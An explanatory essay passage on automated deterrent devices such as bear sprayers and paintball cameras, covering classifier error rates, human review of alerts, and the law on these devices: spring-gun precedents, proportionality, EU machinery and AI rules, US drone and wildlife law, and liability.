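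The uncertainty in the original alert also disappeared as people passed the alert on. The software had flagged a possible gun for review, but officers set off in response to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon. WMAR's *Body cam footage shows officers second guessing AI alert* indicates that some officers doubted the alert at the scene, but by then they had detained a teenager.

A deterrent device can keep a cancelled alert from leading to a discharge by allowing only one way to trigger the spray. If a reviewer cancels an alert, the device should withdraw it from every phone and cut power to the valve, so that a second person can't approve it from an old message. An approval should also expire after a few seconds. Otherwise, if an owner approves spraying a bear, the device may spray a neighbour who has since come to chase it away.

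Fewer than 1% of the thousands of Omnilert alerts since 2023 required a call to the police. If the same software had controlled a sprayer without a human check, more than 99% of discharges would have been unnecessary. The human reviewers evidently filter out many alerts, but that percentage doesn't show whether they ever cancelled one about a real weapon. They also took one to two minutes, long enough for someone walking at an ordinary pace to cover 84 to 168 metres.

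Allen is Black, and his grandfather suspects racial bias. The inspector general found none in the alert, reasoning that the software doesn't take race into account and reacted to the position and movement of the student's hand. But software with no information about race can still make more mistakes with one group than another, and only error rates for each group could show whether this software does. The grandfather also asked whether the principal would have called the police about white students. People who review alerts can also be biased, but a single case isn't enough to test for that.

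Alerts may also change how people see a neighbourhood. Chicago's police used ShotSpotter, a network of microphones that detects gunshots. The Chicago Office of Inspector General's *OIG Finds That ShotSpotter Alerts Rarely Lead to Evidence* (2021) concluded that police responses to the alerts rarely produced evidence of a gun crime, and that the technology's presence changed police behaviour. A lack of evidence doesn't prove an alert was false, because a gunman can leave before the police arrive. But officers who get many alerts from one street may become more suspicious of everyone on it, whether or not the alerts are correct. A village guard who gets a bear alert from the same orchard every night could likewise be too quick to approve the next one.

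### How often people make the same mistake

People also make identification mistakes, sometimes with far worse results than spraying a child, although critics often compare automatic devices with a careful person who would never do that. Hunters offer the closest comparison because they also have to distinguish people from animals outdoors, often in poor light. Accident records in several countries include people whom hunters shot after mistaking them for deer, boar or other game. The victims are often members of the shooter's own party, so knowing that others are nearby doesn't always prevent the mistake.

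Such records are difficult to turn into an error rate. Suppose a region's hunters fired 100,000 shots in a season and two hit people mistaken for game. That is one mistake in 50,000 shots, but a comparison with a sprayer's error rate would require dividing two by the number of people the hunters saw and could have mistaken for game, which nobody counts. With 200,000 such encounters, the rate would be 1 in 100,000, and with 10,000, it would be 1 in 5,000.

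Hunting accident records also leave out most misidentifications. If a hunter mistakes a mushroom picker for a boar and raises the rifle but then lowers it, the mistake goes unrecorded. So do many mistaken shots that miss. A log from a bear sprayer in silent mode would include all the equivalent errors, so comparing it with hunting accidents would make the device look worse than it is.

The comparison can also mislead in the other direction, because the device makes many more decisions. Suppose 1,000 people use a path each month. A guard who judges only 20 of them and is wrong once in 200 judgments makes an average of one mistake every ten months. A device that judges all 1,000 and is wrong once in 1,000 judgments averages one mistake a month, although its error rate is a fifth of the guard's.

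### What would show that a machine does better

A machine could plausibly end up making fewer mistakes than the people it replaces. A classifier doesn't get bored or frightened, and with a thermal camera it can detect a body that people would miss in the dark. Hunters sometimes shoot at the wrong target because they expect to see a deer and are excited when they think they have found one. A device can also learn bad associations, such as the one between night and bears that worries the Tibetan team, but once its makers find such an error, they can correct it on every device they sell.

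Guards can do things that are harder to build into a camera, such as calling out and listening for an answer, or remembering that the pickers are working late this week. Someone holding a can of spray may also wait until a shape stands up before using it, but a device that has to fire within a fraction of a second can't wait.

A fair test would give people and the software the same task. A device could run in silent mode at a real site and record everything that passes. Trained people would then judge the same video in real time, within the same time limit and without seeing the software's answer. Another group would see that answer before deciding, because a person with machine advice may do better than either alone but may also copy the machine's mistakes. Someone with more time and better pictures would establish what had passed.

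The test would need people to pass the camera about 23,500 times to distinguish a device that misjudges 1 person in 1,000 from operators who misjudge 2 in 1,000. This figure assumes that the device and the operators make their mistakes independently and that the researchers accept a one-in-five chance of missing the difference. Crouching adults, children and wheelchair users would again need enough passes of their own.

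The right comparison for a device's error rate depends on what the device replaces. A sprayer that replaces a hunter waiting in the dark with a rifle could cause less harm even if it makes somewhat more mistakes, because its mistakes seldom kill. But if nobody would otherwise guard the orchard, every person the device sprays is an additional victim, and having a lower error rate than a hunter does not justify that harm.

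## Law, proportionality and responsibility

Long before cameras could classify people, landowners used devices that injured people in the owner's absence, such as spring guns. A spring gun, often a shotgun, fired when someone tripped a wire. It had no means of classifying its target, so it could hit a thief, a child or a lost walker. The cases and statutes about spring guns are the closest legal precedent for a paintball camera or a bear sprayer.

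### Spring guns and mantraps

An Englishman named Holbrook set a spring gun in his walled garden because thieves had stolen tulips and other plants worth more than £20. The gun's wires crossed the paths about 38 centimetres above the ground, and he posted no warning. According to Quimbee's *Bird v. Holbrook*, a nineteen-year-old named Bird went in to catch an escaped peafowl, and the gun wounded him badly above the knee. The wires were visible, but Bird had not noticed them.

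The Court of Common Pleas decided for Bird in 1828. According to *Bird v Holbrook*, an injured trespasser's claim at common law depended on whether he had received notice of the danger. Eight years earlier, in *Ilott v Wilkes*, judges had refused damages to a man who entered a wood knowing that it contained spring guns. Mr Justice Burrough gave a broader reason for siding with Bird, which was that "no man can do indirectly that which he is forbidden to do directly". If Holbrook had been in the garden himself, he would have had no right even to detain Bird.

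Parliament banned spring guns in 1827, after Bird's injury but before the judgment. Section 31 of the UK's *Offences against the Person Act 1861* re-enacted the ban and still applies in England, Wales and Northern Ireland. The offence is setting a "spring gun, man trap, or other engine" calculated to kill or inflict grievous bodily harm (really serious injury) on "a trespasser or other person". The section exempts ordinary vermin traps, and engines set in a dwelling house at night to protect it. Anyone who takes over land and knowingly leaves such an engine in place counts as having set it. A house buyer could therefore commit the offence by knowingly leaving the previous owner's device armed, if it was dangerous enough.

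The Court of Appeal's *Cockburn, R v* (2008) applied the section to a home-made trap. Nigel Cockburn had hung a steel object with about 20 long nails from the roof frame of his shed, so that it swung down when someone opened the door. An army officer lawfully investigating the property pushed the door open with an arm across his face, and a nail punctured his forearm. Cockburn argued that gravity had moved the object, so it wasn't an engine. The judges rejected this and said courts should examine such objects pragmatically. They also accepted that the prosecution only had to prove he recognised the risk of death or grievous bodily harm.

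The judges left one older limit in place, from the 1964 case Munks. A man had arranged electric wires to shock his wife if she came in through a window, and the court held that the wires were not an "engine" because they were an electrical device rather than a mechanical one.

In the best-known American case, *Katko v. Briney*, Edward Briney responded to years of break-ins at an empty Iowa farmhouse by rigging a shotgun in a bedroom to fire when the door opened. According to Petersen, he first aimed at stomach height and then lowered the gun to leg height at his wife's suggestion. Nobody could see the gun from outside the room. Katko, who had stolen from the house before, opened the door and suffered a severe leg wound. He pleaded guilty to petty larceny, paid a $50 fine and sued the Brineys. A jury awarded him $20,000 in compensation and $10,000 in punitive damages, and the Iowa Supreme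 Court upheld the award in 1971.

According to LexPlug's *Katko v. Briney Case Brief*, owners may not protect property with force intended or likely to cause death or serious injury unless the intruder threatens the occupiers with death or serious injury, because human life and safety outweigh an owner's interest in keeping trespassers out. Katko was a thief, so the Brineys would still have lost if their spring gun had been able to recognise thieves.

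One judge dissented, arguing that the jury should have considered whether the Brineys meant to hit an intruder or only to frighten one. Iowa later added criminal liability, and the Iowa Code's *Spring guns and traps* (2017) prohibits setting a spring gun or trap that is intended for a person to spring and can cause that person serious injury.

### Whether the old rules reach a classifier

In *The Spring Shotgun Case, and What it Tells Us About Security Robots*, Meyerowitz (2019) considers what *Katko* implies for robots. There seems to be no reported appeal about a device that classifies people, warns them and then fires something less deadly than a bullet, so lawyers can argue either way.

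Deterrent devices arguably differ from spring guns in harm, notice and selectivity. Section 31 and the rule in Katko concern death and serious injury, and a lamp or a squirt of water causes neither. A device that speaks before it acts also gives the notice that Holbrook did not. A classifier is meant to keep the device from acting against the innocent, whereas a spring gun fires at anyone who touches the wire.

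The opposing argument relies on Burrough's principle, which isn't limited to deadly force. Holbrook could not have arrested Bird, let alone shot him. Likewise, a homeowner may not fire a paintball at a stranger merely because the stranger's face is unfamiliar, and so may not use a camera-controlled device to do it. A warning doesn't help someone who can't hear it. Better classification only makes the device more likely to hit the people its owner chose, and the owner may have had no right to hit them.

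The second argument is stronger for projectiles and irritants. A paintball can destroy an eye, and an owner who has read a safety leaflet about masks would find it hard to deny recognising the risk. A paintball camera also has a gun with moving parts, so its owner probably could not rely on Munks. The first argument is more convincing for a lamp, a voice or low-pressure water, though an owner could still be liable for negligence if someone slipped.

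The American Law Institute's Model Penal Code of 1962, which many US states have used in writing their own laws, drew a similar line. The code allows a device to protect property only if its owner has not designed it to cause death or serious injury and does not know that it creates a substantial risk of either. Using the device must also be reasonable in the circumstances, and the device must be of a kind people customarily use for the purpose, unless the owner takes reasonable care to let probable intruders know about it. The water jet in the hen-run example could meet these conditions if the farmer put up a sign, but Eve would have trouble meeting the condition on death and serious injury.

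Some deterrents are illegal however accurate the classifier is. In Great Britain, the Firearms Act 1968 prohibits weapons designed to discharge a noxious liquid or gas, unless the government has authorised them. Members of the public therefore can't own pepper spray, and a garden device that sprayed it would also be illegal.

### Proportionality when the owner is absent

Proportionality requires that the threat justify the harm a measure may cause. Force used to defend property must be necessary, so it is not justified against a person who would leave if asked. It must also be reasonable given what is at stake. Blinding a thief to save a bicycle would be disproportionate even if nothing else would stop the theft.

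Courts usually judge the force used against one person, whereas the expected-loss calculation used earlier to set a threshold adds up gains and losses over all passes. A gun that fires at people who are each 98% likely to be intruders will hit two innocent people in every 100 shots on average, and the calculation can justify this if stopping the other 98 is worth enough. In court, the owner would need some other excuse for injuring an innocent visitor, who posed no threat.

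A human defender who uses force on an innocent person is usually excused by a mistaken belief. English criminal law judges force by the facts as the defender honestly believed them to be, and in a civil claim the belief must also be reasonable. An owner who is asleep when the camera fires has no belief about the person on the path, and at most believed when arming it that anyone it fired at would be a burglar. That belief would be hard to defend in the invented suburban example, where only about 1.3% of the shots were aimed at a burglar, or if the maker had published no error rates.

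English law gives householders more latitude to use force against an intruder, but only when they are in or partly in a building and are defending themselves or someone else. This latitude would not cover the use of a camera to guard a car in the drive.

The balance is different for animals. A bear isn't legally responsible for trespassing, but in Japan the alternative to driving it away is often to kill it. Spray that hurts a bear for an hour may be proportionate if it saves the bear from being shot and keeps people safe. Spraying is harder to justify if an electric fence or picking the fruit earlier would also keep the bear out.

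The UN Office of the High Commissioner for Human Rights' *Guidance on less-lethal weapons in law enforcement* (2020) sets out general principles on force and the threshold for using each kind of weapon, with examples of lawful and unlawful use. It isn't a treaty, and it is written for law enforcement rather than farmers or homeowners, but it is a useful comparison because a private owner normally has less authority to use force than a police officer.

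For rubber bullets and similar projectiles, the guidance generally limits direct fire to shots aimed at the legs or lower abdomen of a violent individual who poses an imminent threat of injury. A remote operator could try to apply this test from a live picture, though a poor view would make it harder. Eve's automatic mode instead tests for an unfamiliar face and five seconds without retreating, which don't establish violence or a threat of injury. The shot to the chest in its promotional video is also outside the recommended target area.

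### Product rules in the European Union

A manufacturer that sells a deterrent device in the European Union must comply with product-safety law, whether or not the device has hurt anyone. The main law will be the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation. It replaces an older directive on 20 January 2027, according to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026).

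The regulation defines machinery broadly as a set of linked parts, at least one of which moves, with a drive system and a specific application. A sprayer with a powered valve or a gun on a motorised mount could fit this definition, but a fixed lamp could not. The regulation excludes weapons, which it does not define, and household appliances that fall under EU electrical or radio rules. If a paintball camera counts as a weapon, national weapons law is the main control. If it counts as machinery, its maker has to explain how it meets the requirements for protecting people from ejected objects, even though it is designed to shoot at them.

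Article 1 of the regulation aims at a high level of protection for people, "where appropriate" for domestic animals and property, and "where applicable" for the environment, so a neighbour's dog is within its scope. It does not mention wild animals, and the regulation's environmental requirements mainly concern machines that apply pesticides, so a manufacturer could comply without measuring how often a fox repeller activates against hedgehogs.

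*The new Machinery Regulation is published*, from the European farm-machinery industry group CEMA, says the regulation is meant to cover autonomous mobile machinery better. Such a machine generally has to work inside a protected enclosure or detect nearby people, domestic animals and other obstacles that could be at risk. A supervisor must be able to monitor and stop it remotely. These rules would suit a patrol robot with a water jet, but they don't apply to a bear sprayer bolted to a post because it doesn't move, even though it makes the same kind of decision about what is in front of it.

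The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, also requires makers of systems it classes as high-risk to manage risks, use suitable training data, keep logs, test accuracy and design the systems so that a person can oversee and stop them. The Act was due to apply these requirements directly to high-risk AI in machinery until *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), often called the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed that when it took effect on 27 July 2026.

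The new articles, reproduced in *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act*, require the European Commission to write the AI Act's high-risk requirements into the Machinery Regulation through further legislation that must apply by 2 August 2028. The new requirements must reflect the AI Act's rules on human oversight, logs, monitoring after sale and reporting of serious incidents. Until that legislation applies, makers must meet the Machinery Regulation's general safety requirements but not the detailed AI duties. EUROGIP points out that how well the arrangement works will depend on what the Commission writes.

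The Omnibus also narrows the term "safety component", which helps determine whether a system is high-risk. Under recital 7 of the European Union's text, an AI system has a safety function if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to the health and safety of people or to property. Systems intended solely for automation or convenience don't count. A person detector that blocks a sprayer clearly has a safety function. The maker of the bear classifier that opens the valve could say the classifier merely automates a farm task, even though its errors can hurt people. A maker who adds a person detector might then take on duties that a competitor avoids by leaving it out. Regulators could prevent this by treating every classifier that can cause a discharge as safety-relevant.

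Eve Pro may fall under another part of the AI Act because it recognises faces from a distance. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives 2 December 2027 as the start date for high-risk duties on stand-alone systems in fields such as biometrics. The Act generally forbids organisations that use remote identification systems from acting on a match until two qualified people have confirmed it. That safeguard suits Eve poorly because Eve fires when it *doesn't* find a match. The Act's duties for users also exempt people acting in a purely personal capacity, which includes most homeowners, though the maker's duties would remain.

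### Weapons on drones in the United States

In 2018, Congress made it unlawful to operate a drone carrying a dangerous weapon without authorisation from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), with a civil penalty of up to $25,000 per violation. The definition of a dangerous weapon, taken from another statute, covers anything used for, or readily capable of, causing death or serious bodily injury. A rifle clearly qualifies, and a paintball gun that can blind someone probably does too, while a loudspeaker normally doesn't. Pepper spray is less clear because it can cause lasting injury but seldom does.

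Even if bear spray is not a dangerous weapon, other rules restrict its use on a drone. The FAA's ordinary rules for small drones prohibit carrying hazardous material, which normally includes a pressurised can of irritant. Bear spray is also a registered pesticide in the United States, and federal law requires users to follow the label, which typically allows spraying only bears that are attacking people or appear likely to do so. Using an automatic sprayer to protect persimmons from a bear would violate such a label even if the system never mistook a person for a bear.

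FAA flight rules don't apply inside buildings, so they don't settle whether schools may use pepper-spray drones in their hallways. State law on weapons, assault and schools still applies there. States also differ on armed drones outdoors. A 2015 North Dakota law, for example, barred police from putting lethal weapons on drones but did not bar less-lethal weapons.

Using an unarmed drone to chase animals can also be illegal. The federal Airborne Hunting Act prohibits using an aircraft to harass wildlife, which it defines to include disturbing, chasing and driving animals. People protecting crops or livestock can be exempt if they act under a state or federal permit. Anyone using the farm drone that Temesgen and colleagues built to chase deer in Minnesota would therefore probably need a permit outside a research setting.

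### Protected animals

The EU's Habitats Directive prohibits deliberately killing or disturbing strictly protected animals, including brown bears in most of the Union. Authorities can grant exceptions to prevent serious damage to crops or livestock or to protect public safety, if there is no satisfactory alternative and the exception doesn't harm the species' conservation. The Birds Directive bans deliberate disturbance only when it is significant for the protection of birds.

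A deterrent disturbs animals on purpose, so a literal reading of the ban on deliberate disturbance could cover every siren aimed at a bear. European Commission guidance excludes occasional disturbance that is unlikely to have a harmful effect, such as scaring a wolf away from a sheep enclosure. Driving a bear from an orchard twice a year looks similar, but driving it from its main feeding area every night or injuring it does not.

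Whether an accidental hit on a protected animal is unlawful depends on what "deliberate" means. In a 2006 case about fox snares in Spain that might also have caught otters, the European Court of Justice held that capture or killing is deliberate if the person intended it or at least accepted the possibility. Spain won because the Commission had not proved that the authorities intended to catch otters, or even that otters were present. An owner who arms a device after its silent-mode pictures have shown a lynx labelled as a fox could not rely on the same gap in the evidence. However, the rule could reward owners for not checking which animals are present. Owners would have less to gain from ignorance if authorities required a site survey before allowing a device that could injure protected species.

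In the United States, the Endangered Species Act prohibits "taking" endangered animals, a term that includes harassing, harming, pursuing and wounding them. The government's definition of harassment covers intentional or negligent acts that are likely to injure an animal by significantly disrupting normal behaviour such as feeding or breeding. Using a repeller that kept an endangered fox from its den could meet that definition even if the owner wanted to scare only raccoons. A permit can allow incidental harm to protected species, usually with conditions to reduce it.

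The Migratory Bird Treaty Act prohibits killing migratory birds without permission but doesn't prohibit merely disturbing them. Successive administrations have disagreed over whether accidental killing violates the Act, and in April 2025 the Interior Department returned to the view that it doesn't. Another law protects eagles from disturbance.

### Licensing by site and operator

Australia controls the Felixer more strictly than a typical security camera because its cartridges contain the poison 1080. Suppliers may provide this restricted chemical product only to people whom a state or territory has authorised to use it, and authorisation normally involves training. The national pesticides regulator sets conditions through a product's label or a permit, and users who ignore them can face penalties.

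Conditions on the use of 1080 generally cover where it is used as well as who uses it. Depending on the product and state, users may have to notify neighbours, put warning signs at entrances and keep the poison a set distance from homes. These conditions make up for some of the Felixer's known weaknesses. For example, its beams might not recognise a crawling baby, so keeping it away from homes helps protect babies.

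Regulators could license bear sprayers in a similar way. An operator would complete a course, survey the site and run the device there in silent mode before receiving permission to load it. The permit could limit use to the months when herders or fruit pickers are away, and expire after a software update. These requirements seem reasonable for a device that can spray a stranger in the face without human approval, although they would be excessive for a garden lamp and applying for permits would take farmers' time.

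### When a device hits a delivery worker

Suppose a camera in automatic mode fires a paintball at a delivery driver walking to a front door and damages her eye. In England and the United States, visitors normally have implied permission to walk up to the door, so she isn't a trespasser. Several people may share responsibility for the injury, depending on what went wrong.

The owner is the most obvious defendant, because they armed the device and pointed it at a path that visitors use. The driver could claim negligence, or battery on the ground that the owner intended the camera to hit the people it selected. Blaming the software would probably not help the owner, since courts in the spring-gun cases held owners responsible for what their devices did in their absence. Liability insurance may not pay either, because policies commonly exclude injuries that the policyholder intended. The owner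 might then have to pay personally, as the Brineys did in the spring-gun case Katko v. Briney, when they sold 80 acres of farmland to pay Katko.

An installer may be liable if poor work caused the shot. Read and colleagues found that a rock in front of one Felixer beam made the device misclassify wallabies. Mounting a gun so that its action zone included the public pavement would be a comparable fault. An installer who followed the maker's instructions and warned the owner about the pavement would have a good defence.

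**The maker** may be liable for a defective design, a faulty unit or inadequate instructions. Under the EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, software counts as a product and an injured person doesn't have to prove that the maker was careless. A product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety that people are entitled to expect. PaintCam's claim that Eve wastes no paintballs on innocent passers-by would raise that expectation. The maker can also be liable for a defect introduced by its own software update. Terms that the owner accepted in an app don't bind the driver.

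Makers can foresee injuries that each owner would regard as freak accidents. If a company sells 10,000 cameras and each wrongly shoots someone once in ten years on average, the company should expect 1,000 victims a year.

A farmer who builds a bear sprayer from parts may be both its owner and its manufacturer, because the European Union's definition of a manufacturer includes someone who makes machinery and puts it into service for their own use.

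**The remote operator** is responsible if they approve the shot carelessly, and their employer will usually be liable as well. If the system fires unless someone stops it, the injured driver might instead show that the company employed too few people to answer the alerts. An operator who rejected the shot in time would have a strong defence if a software fault fired the gun anyway, and the maker would come under scrutiny instead.

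Courts can often hold more than one of these parties liable for the whole loss and let them divide it among themselves. To divide it fairly, the parties need a log that shows whether the cause was a wrong label, a stuck valve or an operator's command. The revised EU directive allows courts to order a company to disclose such evidence, and to presume that the product was defective if the company refuses, but this is of little use if the device stored no pictures.

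### When it hits a neighbour's dog

The law generally treats a dog as property, so the neighbour would claim the veterinary bills or the dog's value and usually receive little for its suffering. Animal-welfare law may add a penalty. In England and Wales, a person commits an offence by causing a pet unnecessary suffering if they knew, or ought reasonably to have known, that their act was likely to do so. The owner of a pepper-ball gun who kept it armed after it had hit one dog could hardly argue that a second hit was unforeseeable.

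A landowner is not automatically entitled to harm a dog that wanders onto their land. In England, a person who injures or kills a dog to protect livestock can have a defence to a civil claim if the dog was attacking the animals or about to, there was no other reasonable way to stop it, and the person told the police within 48 hours. Hens count as livestock, so the farmer in the earlier example could have a defence for using some force against a dog breaking into the hen run, but not against one crossing the yard. A classifier that can only label the animal "dog" doesn't distinguish between these cases.
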